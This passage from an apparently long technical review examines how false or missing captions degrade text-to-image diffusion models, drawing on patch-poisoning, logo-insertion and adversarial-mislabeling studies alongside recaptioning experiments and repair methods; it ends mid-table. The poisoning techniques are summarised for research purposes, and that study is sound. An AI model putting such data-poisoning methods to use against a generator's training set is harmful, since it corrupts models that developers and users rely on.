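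An indirect measurement shows the same change. The researchers trained an image classifier on the generator's output and tested it on patched pictures of other things. When 8 percent of the word's captions were false, the classifier mistook these pictures for the target class 0.65 percent of the time. The rate rose to 14 percent when 15 percent of the captions were false, and to 56 percent when 31 percent were false. A classifier trained directly on the mislabelled photographs made the mistake 87 percent of the time even at the lowest level, so the generator had dropped most of the false pairings when they were rare. The threshold varies, however. With a different patch on Caltech15, the classifier trained on the generator's output made the mistake 48 percent of the time at the lowest level, where about 12 percent of the captions were false.

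If caption errors behave in the same way, a captioner that sometimes mentions an absent dog in pictures of leashes would first make the generator draw leashes with dogs too often. The prompt "a dog" would still produce a dog, so a benchmark would have to count leashes as well as check for the dog to detect the problem.

### Words that absorb what captions leave out

A word can pick up extra content even when every caption is true. In another variant, Pan and colleagues put patches only on pictures with correct captions. The generator again produced more patches than the training set contained, but it didn't produce wrong objects.

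Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, studied this kind of absorption under tighter control. They trained small diffusion models on 32 × 32 pictures, with 2,048 each of red circles, blue circles and red triangles. Instead of a written caption, the models received a list of numbers for the shape and colour. The researchers then asked for a blue triangle, which the models had never seen.

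A model trained on complete descriptions could learn shape and colour separately and draw the blue triangle correctly. The researchers then left the colour out of some descriptions of red triangles. As they left it out of more descriptions, the model drew the requested blue triangle as purple and then red. When no description of a triangle mentioned its colour, the model drew only red triangles.

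The pictures were the same in every version, and all the triangles in them were red. Only the captions changed. When a caption includes "red", the network can link the colour to that word, which also accounts for the red circles. Without the word, predicting red still reduces the squared error, but the network can only link the colour to "triangle".

Park and colleagues summarise the drift with a simple function whose lowest point marks what the model is heading towards. Let $z_1$ be the colour, from 0 for red to 1 for blue, let $z_2$ be the shape, from 0 for a circle to 1 for a triangle, and let $u$ be the share of red triangles with no stated colour. In this notation, the function is

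$$L(z_1,z_2)=\big((1-u)-z_1\big)^2+(1-z_2)^2$$

With complete descriptions, the lowest point is at $z_1=1$, a blue triangle. It is halfway between blue and red at $u=0.5$ and reaches red at $u=1$, while the shape stays correct. The researchers chose this function because it resembles the observed drift, so it describes the drift but doesn't explain why it should be linear.

Park and colleagues withheld true information rather than adding a false mention, and "triangle" kept its own meaning while also gaining a colour. With a false mention, the picture doesn't contain what the word means, so the word can only become linked to something else. In both cases, though, the network learns by using whatever words it has to predict the picture, and a word gains content that no other word explains.

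A false mention should therefore do more harm when the caption also omits what the picture shows. If a photograph of a leash has the caption "a dog", the model has no other word to associate with the leash, so it can learn to associate "dog" with it. If the caption is "a dog on a leash", the model can associate the leash with the word "leash" instead, which should weaken the false association with "dog". None of these studies tested this directly, but it fits the experiments with the patch, which none of the captions mentioned.

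A generator can learn unnamed content without tying it to a particular word. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) inserts logos into training pictures and leaves the captions unchanged, to make a fine-tuned generator add the logo whatever the prompt. A logo that appears with captions of every kind isn't correlated with any one word, so the network should learn it as part of what pictures generally look like. An empty leash would become associated with "dog" only if it appeared more often with that word than without it.

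The experiment by Park and colleagues also shows that a word can seem to have lost its effect when it hasn't. They withheld the colour from half of the red triangles and trained five models. After 2,000 training steps, three still failed to draw a blue triangle when asked in the normal way. When the researchers exaggerated the colour value in the request, the models succeeded after about 1,000 steps. The models had learned to make triangles blue, but "triangle" influenced them towards red more strongly than a normal request influenced them towards blue. A low prompt adherence score is therefore not enough to show that a network has stopped using the colour. The experiment used tiny pictures with two shapes and two colours, and real text contains many more clues, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a full generator.

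### Effects on other words

A wrong association can spread to words whose captions are accurate. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2025) found that poisoning a generator for some prompts also changed its output for others, and identified conceptual similarity between prompts as an important cause. A generator that learned to draw leashes for "dog" might therefore also draw them for "puppy".

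Pan and colleagues saw almost no damage to other words. For prompts other than the target, FID on ImageNette was 22.91 after training on correct captions and 22.88 or 22.94, depending on the patch, after training with mislabelled pictures. About 9 percent of all captions were false at this level of mislabelling, so the network doesn't seem to have learned to discount text in general. But FID would miss many images that don't match their prompts, and the classes were poorly suited to showing whether damage spreads between related words, since a garbage truck has little in common with a French horn or a golf ball.

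Corrupting many words at once can leave a generator unable to produce meaningful pictures even for prompts that nobody poisoned, as Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) attributes this collapse to conflicting supervision, meaning that the training pairs teach incompatible relations between text and pictures. One problem it identifies is overlap in cross-attention, where several corrupted concepts compete for the same regions of a picture.

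This is the best evidence that many local wrong associations can add up to general damage, but it doesn't quite match weakened conditioning. A network that merely stopped using its prompt should still produce coherent pictures, as it does for a blank caption. Failing to produce anything meaningful is more severe, and could mean that the network's denoising ability broke down along with its use of text. Comparing the failed pictures with the same model's blank-prompt pictures would help to show whether it did.

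A captioning model's errors resemble the simultaneous attacks in that they affect many words. But the model also describes most things correctly, so each word has accurate examples that a deliberately corrupted word may lack.

### How concentrated ordinary errors would have to be

In the experiments with the patch, the wrong object appeared in a third or more of the outputs when at least 31 percent of the target word's captions were false. At about 8 percent, the main result was an unwanted detail. The 31 and 8 percent figures are shares of one word's captions, so they can't be compared directly with a captioner's overall hallucination rate, which averages over all words.

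If an ImageNette training set has 1,000 pictures in ten equal classes, mislabelling at the higher rate creates 90 false captions. All 90 contain "garbage truck", so they make up 47 percent of the 190 captions with that word. If the same 90 errors were spread evenly over the ten words, only 9 percent of each word's captions would be false.

For a real captioner, the false share also depends on how common the object is. Let $\pi$ be the share of training pictures that show the object and $f$ the share of the remaining pictures whose captions falsely mention it. If the captioner never overlooks the object, the false share of the word's captions is

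$$h=\frac{f(1-\pi)}{f(1-\pi)+\pi}$$

Suppose the captioner falsely mentions an object in one out of every thousand pictures that don't contain it. If the object appears in 1 percent of the training pictures, 9 percent of its mentions are false. If it appears in 0.1 percent, half are false, and if it appears in 0.01 percent, 91 percent are false. A very low error rate can damage a rare word as much as the poisoning experiments did. But captioners tend to invent objects that often accompany what the picture shows, so this error rate is probably much lower for most rare objects than for common ones.

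An attacker could deliberately concentrate caption errors on a particular word. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) studies pictures that mislead a captioning model into writing wrong captions, which then become training data for a generator. Captioning models also hallucinate without an attacker, but nobody selects those errors for their effect on a particular word.

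Most of the poisoning experiments also fine-tune an already trained generator on a small set of images and captions. Those captions can outweigh what the generator learned earlier, whereas in ordinary training false captions are mixed with true ones from the start. This objection applies less to one experiment by Pan and colleagues, who trained a CIFAR-10 model from scratch and found that it still generated both wrong objects and correct objects with patches. However, they trained it for 1,000 passes through the data, far more than a large generator would get.

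The identical short captions are a bigger difference. Every mention of a garbage truck in ImageNette came in the same sentence, so errors in some of those captions affected every prompt for a garbage truck. In a real dataset, false mentions may be common only in certain kinds of caption. Suppose 10,000 captions correctly mention a dog, 1,000 of them also mention a leash, and the captioner adds 1,000 false captions that say "a dog on a leash". Only 9 percent of the captions that mention a dog are then false, but half of those that mention both a dog and a leash are false. Most of the damage should therefore be confined to prompts that mention both.

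## What training on real captioning models' output shows

Experiments with real machine captions come closest to what developers do, because the mistakes are the captioning model's own rather than ones a researcher chose. They are also harder to interpret, because captions from two models differ in length, vocabulary and detail as well as in how often they mention absent things. Each of those other differences can change how well a generator follows prompts.

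### How often real captions are false

Yu and colleagues took 400,000 pictures from two web collections, Conceptual Captions and SBU Captions, and had two captioning models, LLaVA-1.6 and Share-Captioner, describe each picture in detail. To estimate how many false mentions the captions contained, they gave a sample of 1,000 to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that reads both text and pictures. GPT-4o listed the objects in each caption, then judged three times whether each one was in the picture. By this measure, 17.0 percent of the objects LLaVA mentioned were absent from the picture, compared with 19.7 percent for Share-Captioner and 18.8 percent for the original web text.

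These rates probably overstate how often captions name an absent object. The instructions for GPT-4o give a two-story building with a flat roof as an example of an item to list. If the building is there but its roof slopes, GPT-4o may well mark the item as not visible. The rate therefore mixes false objects with false details, and GPT-4o also makes mistakes. In their supplement, Yu and colleagues describe hallucinations as a minor part of each caption, typically confined to particular attributes. They sort them into four main types: colour, position, number and specific features.

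One of their examples shows how language habits create a false mention. LLaVA's caption for a picture of a box of gelatine mentions that the box contains four envelopes, "which are likely for mailing purposes". The packets hold gelatine, but "envelopes" and "mailing" often occur together in written text.

The web text was about as inaccurate as the machine captions. These two collections pair pictures with fairly relevant descriptions, and rawer collections can be much worse. *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model* (Brack, Katakol and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a LAION caption about delayed film releases that was paired with a picture of a woman with a sword.

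In the one dataset with measurements for both web and machine captions, recaptioning increased the number of false mentions per caption but hardly changed their share. Web captions mentioned 2.1 objects on average and machine captions 6.5, which works out to roughly 0.4 false objects per web caption and 1.1 to 1.3 per machine caption. The number of correctly mentioned objects also roughly tripled, from about 1.7 to more than 5.

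### The captioner with more hallucinations gave the better generator

Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on each set of captions, using the same pictures. They tested the models on InstructBench, their own benchmark, which has 200 prompts for each of the four types of error. GPT-4o answers a yes-or-no question about each generated picture, such as whether the cat's eyes are open.

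| Training captions | Words per caption | Share of objects absent | False objects per caption (estimate) | InstructBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original web text | 10 | 18.8% | 0.4 | 36.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 118 | 17.0% | 1.1 | 38.8% |
| Share-Captioner | 154 | 19.7% | 1.3 | 41.5% |

Share-Captioner's captions produced the generator that followed prompts best, even though they had the highest rate of false objects and the most false objects per caption. If false mentions were the main influence on prompt adherence, LLaVA's captions should have produced the best generator. The result doesn't show that hallucinations are harmless, or even that Share-Captioner's captions are better.

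Nearly all the difference between the two generators comes from colour, where the scores were 53 and 44 percent. They tied on number and were one point apart on position and features. With 200 prompts, two equally good generators would differ by nine points or more about 7 percent of the time. The supplement reports that both captioners are prone to colour errors but gives no separate rate for those errors. Share-Captioner could have invented more objects but made fewer colour mistakes, and the generator trained on its captions would then score higher on this benchmark.

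Stable Diffusion 2.1 also can't process captions this long, because its text encoder takes at most 77 tokens, as Cheng and colleagues point out. Each word uses at least one token. Unless the researchers found a way around the limit, and they don't describe one, the encoder would cut off at least a third of an average LLaVA caption and half of an average Share-Captioner one. The mailing envelopes come about a hundred words into their caption, so that mention was probably cut off. GPT-4o's rates cover whole captions and could be quite different for the part used in training.

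As further evidence that small caption errors matter, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned two models from the same random seed on different captions and measured how far apart their predictions were. The distance grew and then levelled off, so further training didn't bring the predictions closer together. However, captions of different lengths or styles would have the same effect even if every word were true. A useful control would be two sets of captions from the same captioner, which would differ in wording but have the same error rate.

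Yu and colleagues also tested how well a simple classifier could recognise CIFAR-10 pictures from each generator's internal features. The classifier was right 82.2 percent of the time with the generator trained on web text, 85.0 percent with the one trained on LLaVA's captions and 89.5 percent with the one trained on Share-Captioner's. They present this as a sign that even minor hallucinations affect what a generator learns, but Share-Captioner, which hallucinated more than LLaVA, again gave the better result. More detailed captions are a simpler explanation for the higher accuracy.

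### Three captioners with different habits

Cheng and colleagues avoided the length problem by asking for captions of fewer than 77 tokens. They used three models to caption the 118,000 training pictures of MS-COCO. BLIP-2 produces short, plain captions, uform is a small model whose captions mention many things, and LLaVA falls between them. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to break a sample of 1,000 captions into separate statements, and a LLaVA model to check whether each statement was true. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the larger SDXL on each set of captions and scored the fine-tuned models on T2I-CompBench.

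| Captioner | Objects per caption | Share of statements judged true | Average, SD 2.1 | Average, SDXL | Colour, SD 2.1 | Colour, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 2.12 | 0.931 | 0.3770 | 0.3379 | 0.4962 | 0.4426 |
| LLaVA | 4.90 | 0.911 | 0.3838 | 0.3652 | 0.5406 | 0.4942 |
| uform | 6.52 | 0.831 | 0.3710 | 0.3277 | 0.5246 | 0.4496 |

LLaVA's captions gave the best average with both generators. Cheng and colleagues put more weight on BLIP-2 beating uform, even though BLIP-2's captions mentioned only a third as many objects. They take this as confirmation of their finding from altered human captions that precision matters more than recall.

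The colour scores complicate that conclusion, because uform's captions gave better results than BLIP-2's with both generators. BLIP-2 presumably mentions few colours, and a generator can't learn much about colour words from captions that leave them out. BLIP-2's captions gave better results on shape, texture and position. Because the better captioner depends on the skill, a separate accuracy figure for each type of statement would help.

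The differences are also small. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the best and worst captioners were 0.013 apart on average, compared with a range of 0.11 for the altered human captions. Three captioners are too few to separate the effects of precision, detail and style. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may favour LLaVA's captions because the judge and LLaVA belong to the same model family.

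SDXL scored lower than Stable Diffusion 2.1 with every set of captions, even though it is larger and newer. The fine-tuning may have damaged it. If so, the SDXL results, where LLaVA's lead is largest, partly measure how much each set of captions harmed a good model rather than how much a generator can learn from them. Scores for both generators before fine-tuning would show whether this happened.

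### Why recaptioning helps anyway

Recaptioning became common in 2023, after papers by Betker and colleagues (on DALL-E 3) and Segalis and colleagues reported large gains from it. The second paper has the clearer control. Segalis and colleagues collected 100 human descriptions in a short and a long version, fine-tuned Google's captioning model PaLI on them, and used it to caption 10 million LAION pictures. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 twice on those pictures, once with the new captions and once with the original alt-text.

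Human raters judged that the original Stable Diffusion followed MS-COCO prompts in 29.3 percent of its pictures. Further training with alt-text raised this to 33.4 percent, and training with the new captions raised it to 48.1 percent. On DrawBench, a set of harder prompts, the figures were 15.6, 13.2 and 22.1 percent. Both training runs used the same pictures, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from the captions.

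The new captions were better in several ways. Raters scored accuracy and completeness together, giving the alt-text 2.9 out of 5, the short new captions 3.58 and the long ones 4.3. The new captions also read more like the prompts people write, and Segalis and colleagues credit the gains to this similarity and to the extra information about each picture. *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports better alignment and picture quality from a milder version, in which each training picture had a 50 percent chance of appearing with a machine caption instead of its alt-text.

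A rough calculation shows why extra detail can outweigh extra errors. Suppose that for pictures of a dog with a red collar on a bench, alt-text mentions each of the three things 30 percent of the time and a captioner mentions each 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. All three then appear together in 2.7 percent of the alt-text captions and 73 percent of the machine captions, so the machine captions give the generator 27 times as many complete examples. Even if a sixth of the objects mentioned in each kind of caption were absent from the pictures, the machine captions would still provide a much larger number of accurate examples for that prompt.

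This fits the improvements that Segalis and colleagues describe. Given "A pizza near a pineapple", the original model put pineapple on the pizza, presumably because most of its training pictures with both words in the caption showed that. After training on the new captions, the model put the pineapple beside the pizza. The original model also tended to ignore word order, and mixed up the colours in "A red bench and a yellow clock".

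The success of recaptioning therefore shows that detailed captions with some errors beat sparse captions with some errors. It doesn't show that generators tolerate hallucinations well, because false mentions could reduce prompt adherence considerably even when the net gain is large. To measure that loss, an experiment would have to compare training on machine captions with training on corrected versions of the same captions.

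### Caption quality, density and length

Brack and colleagues compared models that differed only in their training captions. They started each model from Stable Diffusion 1.1, an early version, and continued training it on the same million LAION pictures, four times through in the same order. The captions came from LAION, the 7- or 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-Next, or the larger InternVL2. For testing, they wrote every prompt at four levels of detail and generated ten pictures for each.

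Generators trained on captions from stronger captioning models followed prompts better. Brack and colleagues note that the LLaVA models hallucinated more than InternVL2, so false mentions could have contributed to this result. But the LLaVA models also struggled to write detailed captions of the requested length. Zeng and colleagues found a similarly large effect when they compared five Qwen captioning models. They chose one whose captions led to strong benchmark scores, but did not count the false statements in those captions.

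Generators trained on the more accurate and detailed captions made less attractive pictures, and short prompts gave bland pictures with little variety. Brack and colleagues attribute the loss of attractiveness to the generator's limited capacity, since it has to balance looks against following the text. In Yu and colleagues' results, the original web captions similarly gave the worst prompt adherence but the best FID. Segalis and colleagues, however, found that recaptioning improved both.

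Varying the length of the captions removed most of the drawback. Brack and colleagues recommend choosing lengths at random between 5 and 50 words. The supplement to *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model* gives scores on GenAI-Bench, where a model rates from 0 to 1 how well each picture matches its prompt. Training on LAION's captions gave an average score of 0.602, compared with 0.658 for dense InternVL2 captions and 0.650 for InternVL2 captions of random length.

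In another variant, the captioner wrote as a photographer, poet, historian, detective or one of about fifteen other personas, which lowered the score to 0.631. The researchers had hoped the personas would make the captions more varied, and they consider that idea a failure. False mentions could be part of the reason for the lower score, because the captioner was told to write about things the picture may not show, such as dates and cultural relevance for the historian and underlying tensions for the psychologist. But poetic wording could also have lowered the score, and nobody counted the false statements.

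### A failure that only looks like weakened conditioning

Long captions also make it harder to measure the damage from false ones. Zeng and colleagues trained generators on different mixtures of short and long captions and tested them on GenEval, a benchmark of very short prompts for particular objects, colours and positions. The generator trained only on long captions scored 0.17, and the one trained only on short captions scored 0.47.

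The generator's score rose from 0.17 to 0.49 when the researchers repeated each prompt twelve times. Repetition adds no information, so the generator must already have learned what the words meant, even though a score of 0.17 suggests that much of the prompt had little effect on the image. When a language model expanded the prompts into paragraphs, the score rose to 0.73, better than any result for the generator trained on short captions.

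The low score came from a mismatch between training captions and prompts, which accurate captions could have caused as easily as false ones. This makes comparisons between captioners less reliable. Yu and colleagues trained one generator on ten-word web captions and two on captions of well over a hundred words, then gave them all the same prompts, some of which begin "The image shows", like many machine captions. Some of the difference in their scores may reflect how familiar each generator was with that style. A researcher who suspects weakened conditioning should first try longer or reworded prompts, because a generator that has stopped using a word shouldn't start using it again when only the prompt's format changes.

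### Captions for the parts that cropping removes

A minor experiment by Zeng and colleagues comes closest to a controlled test of false mentions from a real captioner. They captioned the 13.7 million pictures of ImageNet-22K twice with the same model, once from the cropped squares used in training and once from the full pictures. Only the captions of the full pictures could mention things that the crop had removed.

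Training on captions of the cropped squares instead of the full pictures made very little difference. On DPG-Bench, which tests long and detailed prompts, the score was 83.72 with captions of the cropped squares and 83.16 with captions of the full pictures. On PRISM-Bench, which also covers appearance, the score was slightly higher with captions of the full pictures, at 51.3 against 50.8. These gaps are small enough that chance differences between training runs could explain them.

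This is evidence that a modest number of false mentions does little harm to average prompt adherence, and the errors are more realistic than randomly generated ones. But the number may have been very small. A 4:3 photograph loses a quarter of its width when cropped to a square, and photographers usually put the main subject near the middle. Zeng and colleagues didn't count how many captions became false. They also shrank the larger squares before captioning them, so the captioner may have seen finer detail in the full pictures and described them more accurately, which would offset some of the harm. Their high guidance scale may also have hidden many errors if the missing objects were fairly random.

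An average score could also miss the most likely kind of damage. Cropping often cuts an object in half instead of removing it, and Zeng and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that keeping the original caption for a cropped picture may teach generators to draw partial objects. A generator could learn to draw "dog" as half a dog at the edge of the frame, and an automatic judge might still accept the picture as showing a dog.

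Brack and colleagues captioned the same pictures at full and reduced resolution. A captioner presumably guesses more of the details when the picture is small and blurry. Generators trained on the full-resolution captions did slightly better, but the differences were within the margin of error.

### Invented species and makes of motorcycle

Average scores can hide serious damage to how a generator learns particular words, and the DALL-E 3 paper describes a likely case. Betker and colleagues noticed that their captioner often invented a genus and species for botanical drawings, even when the correct name was written on the drawing. With birds, it either invented a species or didn't name one. They report that DALL-E 3 is unreliable when a prompt asks for specific plants or birds, and they blame the captions.

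Their account fits weakened conditioning best, but only for the names. If "kingfisher" appears in captions for all sorts of birds, it gives the generator little more information than "bird" does, so the generator draws a bird of some kind. The rest of the prompt can still work normally. The generator could also learn a wrong association. If a captioner called every small brown bird a house sparrow, the prompt "house sparrow" would often produce wrens and buntings. The word "unreliable" could describe either result.

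The simplified guidance rule gives some support to the second possibility. Suppose a captioner describes a hundred equally common bird species, naming one bird in five correctly and otherwise picking a wrong species at random. An ideal network without guidance would draw the requested species 20 percent of the time. At a guidance scale of 3, it would do so more than 99 percent of the time, because the captioner still gives each name to the correct species far more often than to any other single species. An ideal network with guidance should therefore easily overcome purely random naming errors. But real networks can do much worse, as happened with the colour words in the moving-letter videos.

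Betker and colleagues observed the problem with species names but did not test its cause by training a version of DALL-E 3 on correct names. Rare species would be hard to learn even from perfect captions, since few pictures show them. Captions that omit species names could also explain the problem just as well as captions that invent them. The easiest check would be to generate many pictures for each name and have a bird expert identify them. If most of the pictures for one name showed the same wrong species, that would suggest the model had learned to associate the name with that species.

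The paper by Segalis and colleagues seems to contain the same kind of error, although they don't discuss it. The alt-text for one of their example pictures identifies a 2013 Ducati Monster motorcycle, then continues with the irrelevant words about bedroom furniture. Their captioner's short description is "A green benelli motorcycle". Benelli is a different manufacturer, and the alt-text is more likely to be right because it gives the exact model and year. Recaptioning therefore removed a false mention of furniture but probably added a false make. One of the human captions shown in the paper names the make of a car, so fine-tuning on such examples may have taught the captioner to name makes whether or not it could recognise them.

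Captioning models are therefore likely to do the most harm to proper names and technical terms. Alt-text often gets these right, because the person who posted the picture knew what it showed. Keeping the alt-text for some training examples preserves part of that knowledge but also brings back text about things not in the picture.

### How captions change the people in the pictures

Brack and colleagues also tested whether captions affect social bias. They generated 100 pictures for each of 150 occupations and compared the proportions of men and women in them with those in the training pictures and captions. The machine captions closely matched the gender balance of the training pictures, but LAION's captions did not. The generators trained on the two main sets of machine captions produced similar proportions of men and women, while the proportions from the generator trained on LAION's captions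 were noticeably different.

All of these generators trained on the same pictures, so the captions must have caused the difference in what the generators drew for the same word, even though no one had planted errors in the captions. The direction of the change was hard to predict. LAION's captions contained a much lower proportion of male terms than the machine captions, yet the generator trained on them still drew more men than the original Stable Diffusion did. For "psychologist", the gender ratio was below 30 percent in the training pictures and captions but about 80 percent in the generated pictures. The researchers suspect this happened because psychologists are rare in the dataset.

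Omissions could explain the puzzle about LAION. Suppose 100 pictures of bakers show 70 men and 30 women. The captions use "man" for 10 of the men and "woman" for 20 of the women, and otherwise just "baker". Only a third of the gendered captions are then male. But the captions with just "baker" describe 60 men and 10 women, so an ideal network given the prompt "a baker" draws a man 86 percent of the time. If people tend to mention gender when it surprises them, a word like "baker" used alone can become more strongly associated with men, even when many captions contain female terms.

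Brack and colleagues don't test this explanation, and they suggest that the pictures, the captions and the text encoder interact in a more complicated way. Counting men and women only in the pictures whose captions don't mention gender would be an easy way to check it. The example involves the same absorption that Park and colleagues produced with red triangles, and it contains no false statements.

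### True statements about absent things

A caption can name something absent and still be accurate, as in "a beach with no people". Captioning models often produce such captions. Yu and colleagues give four long captions as examples, and three state that the picture contains no text. One of these three also says that the sky is "devoid of any clouds" and mentions the absence of human activity.

An ideal network would learn from these statements to leave people out when the prompt says so, because "no people" is as informative about a picture as "people" is. A network that treats its caption as a bag of words would instead be trained on the word "people" paired with an empty beach, as if the caption had falsely said people were there. Segalis and colleagues saw that tendency in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Newer text encoders represent a word differently depending on the words around it, which should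 reduce the problem.

If a network does ignore the "no", the damage depends on which pictures captioners use it for. If a captioner adds "there is no visible text" to nearly every picture without writing, the word "text" appears about equally often in captions for pictures with and without writing. The word then no longer indicates whether a picture contains writing, which weakens the network's conditioning on it. If the captioner mentions the absence of people only for beaches, streets and landscapes, the network wrongly associates "people" with empty scenery. One could test for both effects by deleting the negative statements from one copy of a training set, training a generator on each copy, and prompting both generators with "people" and "no people".

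## What attempted repairs reveal

Researchers have tried to undo the damage from false captions after training, by using stronger guidance or training further on true captions. They have also tried to prevent it during training by changing how much each caption or word counts. Each method can work only if the damage is of a certain kind, so its results are evidence about what went wrong.

### Stronger guidance in the letter videos

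Zheng and colleagues sampled from their letter-video models at six guidance scales between 1 and 10. For the model trained on true captions, PSNR was highest at a scale of 2, at 12.6 decibels, and fell to 11.5 at a scale of 10.

Guidance partly helped the model trained at a precision and recall of 0.7. At a guidance scale of 5, its size accuracy had risen from 0.66 to 0.80 and its direction accuracy from 0.94 to 0.97. But its PSNR had risen only from 5.0 to 6.3 decibels, compared with a gap of 7.3 decibels to the model trained on true captions. When precision and recall were both 0.3, guidance recovered almost nothing. PSNR varied by less than 0.3 decibels across all the scales tested, and colour accuracy stayed near 0.07.

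Zheng and colleagues explain the colour result by saying that 70 percent of the colour statements were false, so stronger guidance pushed harder towards wrong colours. That explanation doesn't fit how they falsified the captions. They chose the false colours at random, so red was still the most likely colour for a letter captioned "red", at 30 percent against about 8 for each of the others. All colours were equally common in the videos, so the simplified guidance rule raises each of these shares to the power $s$ and rescales them to add up to 1. At a guidance scale of $s = 5$, an ideal network would draw that letter in red 99 percent of the time.

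Size is different because it has only two wrong values. At a precision of 0.3, a letter captioned "small" is small 30 percent of the time, medium 35 percent and large 35 percent. The word is then slight evidence against a small letter, and guidance should amplify that effect.

| Attribute | Precision | Share with the stated value | Share with each wrong value | Ideal accuracy at scale 5 | Measured effect of guidance |
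|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.7 | 70% | 15% | 99.9% | 66% → 80% |
| Colour | 0.3 | 30% | 8% | 99% | Stayed near 7% |
| Size | 0.3 | 30% | 35% | 19% | No meaningful improvement |

The amplified-error explanation can therefore be right for size at a precision of 0.3, but it fails for colour. More likely, the network never learned a usable response to colour words. Its colour accuracy was no better than chance without guidance, so the predictions with and without the prompt probably differed very little in colour, or differed in ways unrelated to the colour named. Guidance multiplies that difference, which doesn't produce the right colour. This looks like an extreme form of weakened conditioning, which guidance can't fix because it can only strengthen a response the network has already learned.

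At a precision of 0.7, size accuracy without guidance was 0.66, close to the 0.70 that the mixture formula predicts. Guidance improved the accuracy, but it remained well short of the ideal. Misplaced letters may explain part of the shortfall, because the measuring program underestimates the size of a letter that lies partly outside the region it checks. The low PSNR also suggests that many letters were still in the wrong place.

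Results from the two models trained at 0.5 are consistent with this account. Guidance restored less colour accuracy in the model trained on half-false captions than in the one trained on half-complete captions. Zheng and colleagues again attribute this to amplified errors, but at a precision of 0.5 the true colour was nine times as common as any particular wrong one. The model trained on half-false captions also started from a lower accuracy, so guidance probably had a weaker correct response to amplify.

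### Further training on true captions

Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned the damaged models on 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 videos with true captions. They went through each set 200 times, at a fifth of the original learning rate (the size of each adjustment). The table shows how much of the lost PSNR this recovered.

| Original captions | Recovery after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Precision 0.9, nothing omitted | 55% on one-letter videos (5,000 videos) |
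| Precision 0.7, nothing omitted | 43%, 21% and 11% on videos with one, two and three letters (5,000 videos) |
| Precision 0.5 or lower, nothing omitted | Almost none, even with 10,000 videos |
| Recall 0.9, nothing false | Complete |
| Recall 0.7 or lower, nothing false | Less than 20% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that false captions teach wrong associations, which the model has to unlearn, whereas incomplete captions leave gaps that true captions can fill. The complete recovery at a recall of 0.9 fits this conclusion. But the model trained at a precision of 0.9 was trained on less informative captions than the one trained at a recall of 0.9. By the earlier calculation for ten equally common colours, a colour word keeps 76 percent of its information at a precision of 0.9 and 90 percent at a recall of 0.9.

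The last row of the table is harder to explain by unlearning. The models in that row were never trained on a false statement, yet they recovered less than 20 percent of their loss. The model trained at a precision of 0.7 recovered an average of 25 percent across the three kinds of video, so at that precision the damage from false captions was apparently no harder to repair than the damage from incomplete ones.

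The differences between the kinds of video also suggest that wrong associations are not the main obstacle. "Red" means the same thing in a video with one letter as in a video with three. If a false meaning of "red" were the main obstacle, correcting it should help both, but recovery was four times as large with one letter. The ability to place several letters and give each its own attributes seems harder to restore. Random false values also hardly give a word a consistent wrong meaning, although the network may have memorised false captions for individual videos.

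General damage to the model's use of text therefore explains these results better, and that damage may not be permanent. Fine-tuning on 10,000 videos for 200 passes gave the network 2 million training examples. The original model trained on true captions needed about 2.5 million, at a higher learning rate, to reach the researchers' target loss. So the repair involved less training on true captions than a new model needed. Most of the gains came in the first 100 passes, which suggests that more passes over the same videos wouldn't have helped much, but more videos might have.

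The experiment lacked a control, a new model trained on the same 10,000 videos. If that model did as badly as the fine-tuned ones, the earlier training on false captions would have been wasted but not harmful. If it did better, the earlier training would have left an obstacle. Results for photographs are more encouraging. Segalis and colleagues took a generator that had originally learned from web text and greatly improved it by training it further on better captions.

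A test of unlearning itself would need systematically false captions. For example, one model could learn from captions that always call red letters "blue" and blue letters "red", and another from captions that never mention colour. If the first model then needed more true captions than the second to draw the right colours, it would have had to unlearn the swapped colour names.

### An objective that allows for wrong labels

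Na and colleagues try to prevent the damage during training. They build the weighted average from their theorem into the loss, so that the network's output for each label can stay clean. In terms of predicted noise, the loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\Big\lVert\,\epsilon-\sum_k w_k\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,k)\Big\rVert^2\,\right]$$

where $k$ runs over the true classes. The method has four steps:

1. The researchers train a classifier to predict the given label, right or wrong, from a noisy picture at any noise level.
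2. They draw up a table of how often each given label belongs to each true class. In most of their experiments they know the table because they made the errors themselves. They can also estimate it from the wrongly labelled data or from a smaller set of checked pictures.
3. For every training picture, the program uses the classifier and the table to calculate

$$w_k=\frac{p(\tilde y\mid k)\;p(k\mid z_t)}{p(\tilde y\mid z_t)}$$

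where $\tilde y$ is the given label. The classifier supplies the denominator. Inverting the table converts the classifier's predictions of given labels into $p(k\mid z_t)$, the probability of each true class.

4. The program runs the generator for the given label and for every other class with a weight above 0.01, averages the outputs using the weights, and compares the result with the noise. To save memory, it adjusts the network only through the output for the given label.

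Suppose a picture of an empty leash is labelled "dog", and 20 percent of "dog" labels are wrong. At high noise, the weights are about 0.8 for "dog" and 0.2 for "leash". The output for "leash" then accounts for the leashes among the pictures labelled "dog", so the output for "dog" doesn't have to. At low noise, the leash is visible, so the weight for "dog" is almost zero and the picture hardly changes the network's response to "dog".

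Na and colleagues prove that the network that minimizes this loss gives the clean predictions, provided that label errors depend only on a picture's class and that the table can be inverted. The second condition matters for wrong associations. The method can't separate leashes from dogs if every picture of an empty leash is labeled "dog" and the label "leash" never appears, but it can if half of the leash pictures are labeled "leash".

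The next table gives results for CIFAR-10 with random label errors. Class-wise FID is FID calculated separately for each requested class and then averaged, so it gets worse when the generator draws the wrong class. The last column shows how accurately a classifier trained only on generated pictures classifies real ones. Each cell gives the result for ordinary training first and the corrected objective second.

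| Wrong labels | FID | Class-wise FID | Classifier accuracy |
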